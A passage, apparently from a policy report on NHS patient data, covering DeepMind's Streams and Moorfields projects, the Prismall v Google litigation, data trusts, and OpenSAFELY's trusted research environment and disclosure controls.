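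Powles and Hodson feared that the first company to get such data would build tools nobody else could match, and that the NHS would then have to buy them on the company's terms. They proposed that the NHS take a stake in products built on its data, or get them free or at a discount, and that it open the data to competing developers. The worry is reasonable, but Streams was weak evidence for it. The app ran a public algorithm that any supplier could use, and Powles and Hodson themselves described as anecdotal the claim that start-ups were avoiding fields DeepMind had entered.

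DeepMind complained to the journal on 15 May 2017, alleging 37 factual errors and unsupported statements, plus breaches of the journal's style rules. *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) prints the complaint. Some of the points are substantial, such as the comparison with ordinary record systems and the claim that DeepMind had not used patient data to develop the app. Others are disagreements that DeepMind labelled as errors. For instance, DeepMind said it was "factually incorrect" that Google's interest in NHS data remained ambiguous.

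Kun, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the paper and published both sides. The two critics replied that they had objected to the lack of a legal basis and contractual protection, and that DeepMind was rebutting accusations they had never made, such as secret misuse of the data. They added that an activity did not become direct care just because clinicians called it that. They also argued that the Commissioner had accepted DeepMind's description of itself as a processor without testing it.

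Dominic King, DeepMind's clinical lead, signed the complaint. Seven weeks later, after the ruling, Suleyman and King conceded that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed and that DeepMind had been wrong not to publicise the work. They wrote that they had treated Streams as technology for clinicians and had not thought that patients and the public should help shape it. By then DeepMind had replaced the agreement with a fuller contract, signed in November 2016, and begun publishing its NHS contracts.

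### The audit, the reviewers and the move to Google

The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters for the audit the Commissioner had required. The firm reported in 2018 that the hospital's current use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used the records only to provide the app. It also recommended ending the 2016 memorandum, according to DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*. The campaign group medConfidential objected that the audit expressly left unresolved why DeepMind had needed 1.6 million records.

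Linklaters also offered a new defence of the testing, arguing that a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Denham asked Caldicott for a view, noting in an August 2018 letter that she knew of no guidance on confidentiality and new technologies such as Streams.

The National Data Guardian (2018) firmly disagreed. Linklaters had relied on a case from 2000 that concerned anonymised data, and the courts had since moved towards asking what the patient would reasonably expect. Caldicott thought this was also the better test in principle, because patients should not be surprised by who has seen their records. The choice of test matters a great deal in practice, because most doctors at the Royal Free would presumably have been comfortable with a project meant to save lives, and a test based on their consciences would have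 ruled out very little.

The Commissioner closed the case in July 2019, satisfied that the hospital had done what it promised.

When DeepMind announced Streams, it also appointed nine independent reviewers, all prominent in technology or medicine, to scrutinise its health work. Powles and Hodson doubted that reviewers DeepMind had chosen would ever denounce it, and noted that the panel had published nothing by January 2017. The panel's first report, in July 2017, was more critical than they had predicted. The reviewers agreed that the original deal lacked clarity and disclosed some minor weaknesses in DeepMind's network.

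The panel's main weakness was that it depended on DeepMind. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, and the panel ended with the change. The Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health in September 2019. Patients had heard for years that DeepMind kept their data separate from Google, but now Google was running the app. The hospital still controlled the records, so this was not necessarily a breach, but the earlier assurances had depended on a corporate structure that Google could change.

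Nurses reported that Streams saved them about two hours a day, according to Royal Free London, but the evidence on patients' health is less encouraging. A 2019 study by Connell and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine compared emergency admissions before and after the app's launch, and also looked at a hospital without the app. Staff recognised kidney injury faster after the launch, but there was no step change in the share of patients whose kidneys recovered. The Royal Free had introduced a specialist response team along with the app, so Streams may not explain all of the faster recognition.

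### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win compensation for everyone in the dataset. He first sued Google and DeepMind under data protection law in September 2021, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass action, Lloyd v Google. In April 2022 he sued them again for misuse of private information, a wrong that judges have developed through case law.

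A claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The court then weighs that expectation against the defendant's reasons for using the information. Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a group without each member signing up. The rules allow this only if everyone in the group has "the same interest" in the claim.

Because of that condition, a court cannot assess 1.6 million people's distress one by one in such an action, so Prismall asked only for the minimum that every member of the group would be owed. The judges therefore had to consider the member with the weakest case. They imagined a patient who went to hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and was not upset by the transfer. The patient's record did not specify the medical condition, and the patient might have posted about the visit on social media. If that patient would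 lose, the group did not share the same interest and the whole claim failed.

The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023. Moss and Goss quote its conclusion that no member of the group, considered on this basis, had a viable claim to "more than trivial damages".

The Court of Appeal agreed on 11 December 2024. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), the judges accepted that patients can normally expect privacy in identifiable medical notes. But a claim has to be serious enough, and one from a patient who has already made the information public may not be. Prismall offered a new definition of the group, but it still did not deal with patients who had published details of their own visits. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), Prismall's barristers, quote the court's remark that such actions will always be "very difficult to bring".

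The courts held that one person could not sue for all the patients in this way. They did not decide that the transfer was lawful, or that no patient had been wronged. The result is still uncomfortable, because one hopeless claim is enough to defeat a joint action for everybody, and the more people an organisation includes in an improper transfer, the more likely it is that at least one of them has such a claim.

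*Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) explains that claimants cannot sue as a group if they seek damages that reflect each person's circumstances, but that too little of the claim may remain if they limit it to what everyone has in common. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) says the ruling has probably ended this kind of case.

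Patients can still sue individually, and someone whose record revealed a sensitive condition might well have a better claim than the imaginary patient did. But few people would risk legal costs for what is likely to be a modest sum. They can also complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order changes or impose a fine but may, as in this case, only ask for an undertaking. *Prismall v Google*, an article by the claimants' law firm Hausfeld, calls on Parliament to extend the collective proceedings that already exist under the Consumer Rights Act to data protection. Without some such reform, a hospital or developer that mishandles a million records faces little legal risk from the patients themselves.

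## Moorfields eye scans and data trusts

DeepMind's project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London went much more smoothly than its Streams project at the Royal Free, even though only the Moorfields project involved training AI models. Moorfields staff removed names and other identifiers before handing over the data, and both parties openly called the work research and got approval for it. Some people still objected that nobody had asked the patients. Supporters of data trusts want to give patients more say in deals like this one.

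### A million eye scans

Pearse Keane, a consultant at Moorfields Eye Hospital, approached DeepMind to ask whether AI could help doctors read optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the back of the eye. The hospital was taking more than 5,000 of these scans a week, according to its patient Q&A, *Google DeepMind*. Experts need time to interpret the scans, and some patients lose sight while they wait.

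*Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (De Fauw, Keane and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan for sharing Moorfields data with DeepMind. The plan covered about a million examinations of patients who had digital eye images taken at Moorfields between January 2007 and January 2017. DeepMind would get the images, diagnoses, treatments, measurements of how well patients could see, the model of scanner, and demographic details such as age.

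In October 2015 the hospital's own research office approved the project's work on anonymised scans. The researchers also wanted to follow how disease progressed, so they needed a second dataset that linked each patient's scans over time. These data were only pseudonymised. A national research ethics committee approved their use in June 2016, followed by the Health Research Authority. Outside bodies therefore reviewed the riskier part of the project, but the hospital approved its own work on the anonymised scans.

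The linked dataset replaced dates with the number of weeks since a patient's first visit. Checks showed that the hospital's anonymisation tool could leave identifying details in a small number of cases. DeepMind and the hospital's IT team wrote a script to delete those details, and Moorfields staff would run it before any transfer.

Neither Moorfields nor DeepMind wrote to patients about the project. Moorfields announced it in summer 2016, months after the first approval, and both organisations put information on their websites. In September, over 130 people attended a public event held by DeepMind, and others watched online. Patients could email the hospital to opt out, but they had to opt out of all research at Moorfields, and this applied only to future projects. The hospital said it could not remove people from research already under way because the data were anonymised. That is a good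 reason for the anonymous scans, but a weaker one for the linked dataset if the hospital could still match codes to patients.

Gareth Corfield, a technology journalist, wrote to Moorfields to say that he had consented to the use of his data only for his own treatment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ICT&health reported that the audience at the September event reacted well at first, but some people grew concerned as the extent of DeepMind's plans became clearer. In the BBC's *Moorfields, Google*, a reporter who was also a Moorfields patient was happy for Google to have the scans, and was more annoyed that an optician could not email new ones to the hospital and suggested showing the consultant a photo on a phone.

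These complaints never grew into a controversy comparable to the one over the Royal Free, probably largely because identifiers were removed and the work was honestly described as research. But nobody seems to have surveyed Moorfields patients, and many may never have heard of the project.

### What the research found, and who kept what

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results. In the first stage of the system, a neural network trained on 877 scans that specialists had partly marked up by hand turned each scan into a map of healthy and diseased tissue. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, used the map to suggest diagnoses and recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

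The researchers then tested the system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the right decision for each. It chose the wrong level of urgency for 5.5% of them. Eight Moorfields experts also judged the scans, and the best two were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time, a difference from the system that was not statistically significant. Five of the eight came close to the system's performance when they could also see a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

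These tests were a form of evaluation access, and they exposed a serious weakness. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. After the researchers retrained the first network with 152 scans from that machine, the rate fell to 3.4%, although they tested it on only 116 patients. A later study tried the system on patients whom high-street optometrists were considering for referral. The system could not process the images of 48.5% of them, and its decisions on routine and urgent referrals were less accurate than those of hospital experts. A developer that tests a model only on data like its training data can easily miss such problems.

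The published system was trained on fewer than 16,000 scans, under 2% of the million in the plan. A million may not have been excessive, since many scans are unusable for training and DeepMind had other research in mind. But a hospital could reasonably release a smaller batch first, and more once the results justified it.

Moorfields got a good deal in some respects. DeepMind cleaned and labelled the hospital's scans, and Moorfields owns the resulting database, which was supporting nine other studies by August 2018. The hospital can use the trained model for non-commercial research. If a product passes clinical trials and wins regulatory approval, Moorfields can use it free at all 30 of its UK sites for an initial five years, according to DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease*.

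Six years later the algorithm was "still not in routine use", Keane told Eye on Optics in *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*.

DeepMind agreed to destroy the scans when the five-year agreement ended, but it kept the models it had trained on them. De Fauw and colleagues wrote that DeepMind knew of no way to recreate patients' images from the models. DeepMind told the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) that a company could compensate the health service with free or discounted products, direct payments, a share of revenue or an improved dataset. Moorfields announced that it would receive free use and the improved dataset, but it did not announce a share of revenue. Patients could not easily check the terms. The panel's report linked to DeepMind's Streams contracts with four hospitals, but not to the Moorfields agreement.

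The arrangements also changed after patients heard about them. In 2017 the plan was to hold the scans in DeepMind's London data centre. In November 2018 the hospital announced that the scans would move to Google's cloud, with access from the UK and the United States at first and possibly from facilities worldwide later. By September 2019 Google Health had taken over DeepMind's agreements, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019). A patient who was content with a London AI company in 2016 might have felt differently about these changes, but could not withdraw from the existing research.

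### What a data trust is

In a data trust, someone other than the hospital or the company would have decided whether to share the scans. Moorfields is an NHS foundation trust, which is a type of hospital organisation, not a data trust.

In a legal trust, trustees hold property or rights and must use them for the benefit of other people, called the beneficiaries. Many pension funds work this way. The trustees owe the beneficiaries a *fiduciary duty*, which means they must put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own. Beneficiaries can sue trustees who break this duty.

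A *data trust* in the strict sense is a legal trust whose trustees hold rights over data, decide who may use the data, and owe their fiduciary duty to the people the data describe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) uses the term this way and treats data cooperatives, which their members run, and ordinary contracts as alternatives.

Others use the name more loosely. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes data sharing, defines a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* calls it an intermediary between data providers, users and other interested parties. A company or committee could meet either description without owing patients any legally enforceable duty.

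In British AI policy, "data trust" first had the looser meaning of a standard set of agreements between organisations, rather than a legal trust. In 2017 Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, reviewed the AI industry for the government and recommended data trusts of this kind as a way for organisations to share data with AI developers. The people whose data was shared would not necessarily have been party to the agreements.

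The government then paid the Open Data Institute (ODI) to run three pilots from December 2018 to March 2019. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich, so none tested data trusts on patient records. According to the ODI's *Data trusts*, Queen Mary University of London and two law firms examined the legal questions.

Out-Law, the news service of Pinsent Masons, one of the two firms, reported the ODI's conclusions. The ODI said trustees should be independent of both the holders and the users of data, and should have a legally binding responsibility for how people use it. But it thought UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose. One difficulty is that English law does not generally treat information as property, so it is unclear what the trustees would hold. The ODI also wanted trustees to consider everyone affected by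 the use of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to put the beneficiaries first.

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, take the opposite view of trust law. They start from the rights people already have over their data, such as the right to see it and to object to some uses. One person who exercises these rights has little influence over Google, but thousands who pool them might have more. Trustees would exercise the pooled rights under "a fiduciary obligation of undivided loyalty" and could negotiate terms with companies on their members' behalf.

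Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts rather than one. A patient who is happy to help universities but not companies could join a trust with that policy, while someone else could choose one that deals with companies for a fee. Members could switch trusts later. This is an attractive alternative to the crude choice at Moorfields, where a patient who objected only to Google had to opt out of all research.

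The proposal would be harder to carry out in the NHS. Trustees could ask for copies of their members' records and object to some uses. But the right to move personal data from one organisation to another applies only if the organisation holding the data relies on consent or a contract to process it, which health bodies usually do not. A data trust could therefore pressure a hospital but could not take control of its records without the hospital's agreement or a new law.

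### INSIGHT and its advisory board

The nearest working example in health is INSIGHT, a research database at Moorfields. It contains eye scans and clinical records from Moorfields and University Hospitals Birmingham, and the hospitals keep adding to it, according to the Health Research Authority's *INSIGHT*. Researchers from the NHS, universities and companies can apply to use the anonymised data.

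According to HDR UK, the national health data research institute, each application goes first to INSIGHT's Chief Data Officer and then to a Data Trust Advisory Board (DataTAB). The board's members include patients and members of the public, who join in a private capacity. The ODI and a charity, Action Against Age-related Macular Degeneration, helped to set it up. The board developed its own criteria for judging requests, according to Pasquarelli, a consultant who worked with the ODI on the project. This is better than asking patients to apply rules the hospital has already written, because the choice of criteria determines the outcome of many requests.

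Despite its name, the board is not a data trust. The Open Data Institute describes its role as assessing applications and making recommendations. HDR UK's *INSIGHT eye hub* reports that the board gave an "advisory recommendation" on one company's early 2021 request, while NHS data controllers kept their responsibility for the data. So the hospitals can apparently overrule the board, and patients who dislike its advice cannot sue its members for breaching a trustee's duty.

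Advice can still matter a great deal, because a hospital that ignored its own patients' board and released scans to an unpopular company would look terrible if anyone found out. But INSIGHT does not appear to publish the board's recommendations or what the hospitals did with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has ever recommended against a company or whether the hospitals followed its advice. HSCIC started a public register of data releases after care.data, and INSIGHT could do the same without giving the board any new powers.

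INSIGHT raises revenue to cover its costs and reinvest in the NHS, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital. The hospital therefore has a financial interest in approving requests, which is another reason to publish. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *New initiative to transform UK eye health research* describes a four-year programme, with £3.7 million from public funders, to expand the database to other NHS sites, including Sunderland Eye Infirmary. The board began with patients from two hospitals and may need members from the new areas too.

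### RETFound

The board's control over scans does not extend to everything researchers make from them. In 2023 Yukun Zhou, Pearse Keane and colleagues published RETFound, a general-purpose model of retinal images, in Nature. They trained it on about 1.6 million images, mostly from Moorfields. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of each image, so nobody had to label the images. Other researchers can fine-tune it, or adapt it to a particular disease, with fairly few labelled examples.

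The team let others download the trained model for non-commercial use. This spread the benefits much more widely than DeepMind's decision to keep its algorithms. For example, Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues, who work in India and the United States, adapted RETFound to detect a sign of retinal damage in people with diabetes (*Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification*, 2026).

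Researchers who build on RETFound do not need the Moorfields images, so they have no reason to apply to INSIGHT, and the board never reviews their plans. The licence rules out commercial use, but somebody has to notice breaches and enforce the licence, and the hospital cannot recall copies already downloaded. For an AI project, the board's most important question may be what will happen to the trained model, and it has to ask before training starts.

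### Objections to data trusts

Trustees chosen by a hospital or developer would be no more independent than DeepMind's review panel. Elections would be fairer in principle, but few patients would vote, and organised groups might win easily. The ODI proposed excluding the holders and users of data from decisions, or at least stopping them from dominating. A patients' charity could appoint the trustees, though a charity that wants a cure may be keener on data sharing than its members are. Strict trusts have the advantage that a court can remove a bad trustee.

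Trustees also need money to pay for lawyers, security experts and staff. If the trust depends on fees from companies, it has a financial reason to approve their applications. It could reduce this conflict of interest by charging the same fee to consider an application whether or not it approves it. Public funding avoids the conflict but makes the trust dependent on ministers, who may want the data released for economic growth. A hospital that sells access and judges the requests itself has a worse conflict than a trust funded either way.

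Delacroix and Lawrence rely on members' freedom to leave, but leaving offers limited protection. A trust can keep a departing member's scans out of new projects, but it cannot easily retrieve copies that a company already holds or remove the scans' influence from a finished model. Trustees could insist that data stay on a system they control and that contracts require deletion on request, but they would still have to tell prospective members that some uses are permanent.

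The hardest problem in the NHS is that a hospital has legal duties it cannot simply give away. Public bodies generally need a legal power to let someone else make their decisions, and a hospital that remains the data controller would still answer to the Information Commissioner if the trustees made a mistake. Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a government that misuses health records but cannot remove trustees. Trustees who are loyal only to their members might also refuse research that would mainly help other patients.

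Defenders of data trusts can reply that Parliament could grant the necessary power, and that people could choose a trust whose terms include helping other patients. A hospital could also keep the final decision but promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects its board's advice. This would be much easier to arrange than a data trust in the strict sense, and it would fix the main weakness of INSIGHT's board.

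Nobody has tested these arguments properly, because no data trust in the strict sense appears to control access to NHS patient records in 2026. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which promotes the model that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, later funded a General Practice Data Trust pilot, but this was a research project rather than a working trust. It explored whether trustees could reassure patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records. In Switzerland, members of MIDATA can choose which studies use their health data, but MIDATA is a cooperative, not a trust.

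## Trusted research environments and OpenSAFELY

A *trusted research environment*, which the NHS also calls a secure data environment, changes what an approved applicant receives, whereas a data trust would change who decides on access to records. Moorfields gave DeepMind copies of its scans and relied on the company to destroy them when the agreement ended. In a trusted research environment, the data stay on a secure computer system, approved people log in to analyse them, and only the results come out. OpenSAFELY is a particularly strict example, which lets researchers study the GP records of nearly everyone in England without seeing any of them.

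### The case against sending out copies

For years NHS bodies shared patient records by removing the names, having the applicant sign a contract, and sending a copy. In *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review for the health secretary, Goldacre and Morley (2022) argue that neither removing names nor requiring a contract is enough to protect detailed national data. A few known details can be enough to find someone in a dataset without names, as the Guardian reporter showed with the UK Biobank volunteer. The match becomes more reliable as the dataset grows, because the person who fits in a small sample might be somebody else, while a dataset of the whole population almost certainly includes the right person.

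Contracts protect data only if the people who sign them are honest, and a larger pool of users is more likely to include someone who isn't. Contracts also slow approvals, because officials can't easily get a copy of the data back once they send it out. Each request makes them anxious, and researchers abandon many projects while they wait.

For about two decades, the Office for National Statistics has required analysts to use its census data inside a trusted research environment. In a typical environment, a researcher opens a remote desktop and works with individual records but cannot download them. A dishonest researcher could still look for a neighbour's record, which OpenSAFELY also tries to prevent.

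### One study, from application to public log

Many British environments follow the *Five Safes*, a checklist that began at the Office for National Statistics and covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains how the University of Oxford team behind OpenSAFELY applies it. OptiFIT, a University of Nottingham study, shows how the process works for a real application. It aims to improve a bowel cancer risk score based on a stool test.

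OpenSAFELY now assesses researchers before their project (safe people). They must take a standard course on handling confidential data and sign an agreement on how they will use it. They must also show that they can write good code and have worked with health records, which is more than most environments require.

The application must explain what the study is for, which data it needs and why it needs OpenSAFELY (safe projects). Research also needs approval from an ethics committee. The Bennett Institute checks that the application is complete and feasible. Before deciding whether to approve it, NHS England, the data controller, consults its data advisory group and a second group with members from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP).

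That second group supported OptiFIT on 11 August 2026, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). It warned that the researchers would have to be open about how they adjusted the score for ethnicity, or people might mistake an attempt at fairness for discrimination. It also asked why the study planned to leave out patients who had registered a national data opt-out, since the legal direction behind OpenSAFELY does not normally require this. Data from a patient who has registered only that opt-out may therefore well be used in other OpenSAFELY studies.

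If NHS England approves the study, the Nottingham team will work with data that contain no names or free-text notes from doctors (safe data). The team must also reduce each patient's data to a single row. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient with three prescriptions for a statin in 2025. A researcher can ask for the date of the first, the date of the last and the total, but can't have a row for each prescription. Researchers therefore have to decide what they need before they extract any data.

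The most unusual part is the way the analysis runs (safe settings). Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, describe it in detail:

1. The researchers write their code on their own computers, using a query language made for health records. OpenSAFELY generates random dummy data with the same columns as the real dataset, so they can check that the code works.
2. They put the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and submit it through OpenSAFELY's own site.
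3. OpenSAFELY runs the code in a container, a package that fixes the exact version of every program the code depends on. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two companies that already store most GP records.
4. The code builds the real dataset, analyses it and produces tables and graphs. The researchers see only those.

A few people can access individual records. The two companies' developers can access the raw records, as they could before, and a small number of OpenSAFELY staff can access versions without names to maintain the system and check data quality.

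A public online log shows which code each team ran and when. The team may keep its code private at first, but must publish it when it shares results, or within 12 months of running it. The Bennett Institute counts this log as part of a safe setting, because a researcher who searched the data for one person would leave a public record. These rules have also led more researchers to share their code. In January 2024, Nab and colleagues found 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers, all with shared code, compared with under 0.5% of medical papers generally.

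### Checking what comes out

Before any table or graph leaves the environment, trained people check that it doesn't identify anyone (safe outputs). UK Biobank didn't have this check, and in 2026 its participants' data appeared in online listings. In OpenSAFELY, researchers first check their own results and explain each file in a request. Two checkers then independently approve it, ask for changes or reject it. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests are finished within a week.

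Small counts are the most obvious way a table can identify someone. If a table shows that one man over 90 in a village has HIV, his neighbours will know who he is. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* therefore tells researchers to remove any count of seven or fewer. But two tables that each follow this rule can still identify someone when read together.

Suppose a team studies people with a rare skin disease. It publishes one table on all the patients in their twenties and another on the men alone.

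| Patients in their twenties | Patients | With heart disease | Patients, rounded | With heart disease, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 17 | 40 | 15 |
| Men | 39 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every count in the two original tables is well above seven, but subtracting one table from the other leaves a single woman, who has heart disease. Anyone who knows about her skin condition can then learn that she also has heart disease.

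OpenSAFELY's minimum count also applies to numbers that readers can work out indirectly, so a checker who sees both tables should block them. But the tables may belong to different projects, and a checker who sees only one can't spot the problem. OpenSAFELY therefore also asks researchers to round counts to the nearest five. The two rows then become identical, and the true difference could be anything from zero to four, so a reader can't tell whether the study included any women in their twenties.

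The minimum used to be five, which worked badly with rounding. If researchers removed every count up to five and rounded the rest, a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. Under the present rule, the smallest published number is 10, which can mean anything from 8 to 12.

Other environments set different thresholds. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets a minimum of 10 and doesn't allow even zeros to be released, while HIC, at the University of Dundee, accepts 5. The right number presumably depends on the data, but these differences look more like habit than calculation. Checkers also have to watch for smuggled data. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS, 2026) warns researchers that it will investigate hidden spreadsheet tabs and text that matches the background colour.

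### What OpenSAFELY has done, and who supports it

The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY for research on Covid-19. In a 2020 paper in Nature, Williamson and colleagues used it to study about 17 million adults, nearly 11,000 of whom had died of causes related to the disease. Men, older people, people in poorer areas, people with diabetes, and Black and South Asian people were more likely to die. Other illnesses and deprivation explained only part of the higher risk for Black and South Asian people. The pandemic was still in its first months, and few other countries could have studied so many people so fast.

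OpenSAFELY later covered the records of more than 99% of England's population. *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* searched 58 million of these records at both companies without moving them. By December 2025 NHS England had approved 200 Covid-19 projects, which had led to over 90 papers, according to NHS England's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* (2025).

GPs resisted care.data, but their organisations back OpenSAFELY. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that the BMA's GP committee for England fully supports OpenSAFELY. Even medConfidential sits on its oversight group, alongside the BMA and RCGP, and the Bennett Institute (2025) counts it and citizens' juries among OpenSAFELY's supporters.

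The design probably explains much of this. OpenSAFELY does not move GP records into a new central database. LMC's *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, a briefing for practices, explains that GPs remain the controllers of their records, and NHS England becomes the controller only of the dataset that a query produces. GPs' representatives also comment on individual studies, and *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists the joint IT committee of the BMA and RCGP among the bodies that must agree to projects on health policy or planning.

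The practices had less choice. In June 2025 the health secretary issued a legal direction to extend OpenSAFELY beyond Covid-19, and NHS England told every practice to have its software supplier switch the service on. Minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026) record that over 80% had agreed by January. That is a good result, but weaker evidence of enthusiasm than if practices had been free to ignore the instruction.

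Commercial use could test this support. In June 2026 the GPs' representatives backed a study of whether the shingles vaccine reduces dementia, although its co-sponsor, GSK, makes the vaccine. They noted that commercial involvement can be contentious and praised the applicants for setting out the public benefit clearly. NHS England's minutes show that they also discussed general rules for commercial applicants at that meeting but did not settle them. An AI company applying now would not know what standard it had to meet.

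### The Goldacre Review and what followed

Ben Goldacre, who led the review, directs the Bennett Institute, and his team there had already built the kind of system the review recommended. That is a reason to read the recommendation with care, but the argument for it doesn't depend on OpenSAFELY. Ministers had already promised a secure environment for the stalled GP collection in July 2021, nine months before the review came out.

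Goldacre and Morley wanted analysts to use trusted research environments for all NHS patient records that posed any privacy risk, unless the patients had agreed to their data going elsewhere. They recommended at most three national environments, because a single one might become a monopoly or fail, while a large number would duplicate work and risks. They wanted each environment to publish a log of everything its users did. They also wanted the NHS to find out where copies of GP data were already going and, once the new environments worked well enough, to shut down as many of those flows as possible.

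They expected researchers to gain from this too. If users can't take the data out of the environment, officials have less to fear from each application and can approve it faster.

The government put up to £200 million into trusted research environments and digital clinical trials. According to Understanding Patient Data, its June 2022 strategy, Data Saves Lives, adopted many of the recommendations. In the British Journal of General Practice, *New initiatives in the English NHS to invest more in health data* welcomed the plans but criticised the government for presenting them as "technical transactions". The paper suggested that the plans would be more likely to succeed if health professionals whom patients know and trust endorsed them. OpenSAFELY's later experience supports this, since the doctors' bodies had helped to shape the service before NHS England wrote to practices.

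### Delay

The faster approvals have been delayed. NHS England announced in November 2023 that OpenSAFELY would expand beyond Covid-19. The legal direction took until June 2025, and applications opened only in February 2026, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). NHS England promised decisions by 31 May, but its advisers were still considering applications in August. The pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it, which leaves little time for the later projects.

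Most of this delay came from legal powers, contracts and rules, and very little came from the technology. Doctors also added little delay, since their representatives gave their advice on OptiFIT eight days after NHS England asked for it. NHS England's *AGD minutes 23rd April 2026* (2026) record the data advisory group's remark that it had already discussed opt-outs for OpenSAFELY several times.

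The panel that approves uses of Scottish health data publishes how many days it took to approve each successful application (HSC-PBPP, 2026). Approval took 19 days for a heart disease trial and 40 days for a study of the shingles vaccine. These may have been simpler requests than a new national service has to handle, but NHS England could easily publish the same figures.

### Cost and difficulty

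NHS England charges £25,000 a year for each OpenSAFELY project. *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* breaks this down into £1,431 for the application, £15,000 for use of the environment and £8,569 for data and administration. NHS England calls the price interim while it works out what the service really costs. The fee would be small for a drug company but could easily rule out a doctoral student or a small charity.

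Some of the expense is hard to avoid, because at least two trained people have to check everything that leaves the secure environment. But sending out copies also has costs, which are spread across the recipients because each has to secure its own copy and clean the same data again. Goldacre and Morley thought the NHS could build secure platforms for less than it costs to digitise one hospital.

Studies also take researchers longer because, as Nab and colleagues concede, it is harder to fix a problem in data you can't see. The dummy data are random, so they don't reproduce the relationships between, say, age and blood pressure, and a team can't use them to find out whether its study is feasible. OpenSAFELY could have generated more realistic data from real records, but chose not to because that would bring back some of the privacy risk. This trade-off is reasonable for a study that counts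 diagnoses, but poor for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Computing power for AI

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than making tables, so Goldacre and Morley (2022) recommended separate funding for AI work in these environments. Four years later, the NHS is still working on the rules for this work. *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* (Allen, 2026) reports that the South West's secure data environment has won money to develop the governance it needs before it can apply to use national AI computers.

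medConfidential does not accept that AI needs looser rules. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that if researchers can build a model inside an environment, they can test it there as well. That is right as far as it goes, and testing usually needs much less computing power than training. But it doesn't help a developer whose model is too big for the environment to run in the first place.

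More computing power alone would not make OpenSAFELY suitable for training large models. Its data have one row per patient and no free text, so they can't be used to train or test a model that reads doctors' notes. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* also allows the release of only aggregated data, and it isn't clear that a trained model qualifies. In June 2026 the GPs' representatives queried the machine learning in a University of Bristol application and postponed their response to a later meeting.

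### Too many environments

England now has more than three secure data environments, because regional NHS bodies have set up their own, including ones for the South West, for Wessex, and for Kent, Medway and Sussex. Goldacre and Morley had accepted that some local environments would be necessary, but wanted as few as possible, all built to one model. A researcher who needs data from several environments may have to apply to each one, learn its system and follow its rules on small counts.

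OpenSAFELY shows that software can deal with part of this. TPP and Optum organise their records differently, but the same query runs on both. OpenSAFELY still needs each company's cooperation. In January 2026 NHS England had only just signed a first contract to restart the service in Optum's system, and was still working on one with TPP.

The Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a new national body, is now funding work to fix these problems. In October 2026 it announced 43 technical projects, one of which will assess what the South West would need to do to adopt OpenSAFELY's tools. In December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced another £7.2 million for eleven research projects that use NHS data. The South West project is only a feasibility study, so researchers will have to wait some time before they can run one analysis across all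 of England's environments.

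## UK Biobank and the 2026 data listings

UK Biobank had far stronger consent than care.data, Streams or the Moorfields project. Its 500,000 participants volunteered for medical research and agreed that scientists around the world could use their data. But for years UK Biobank sent approved researchers copies of the data, and its newer online platform let them export files that nobody had checked. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese marketplace were offering the volunteers' health data.

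### What the volunteers agreed to

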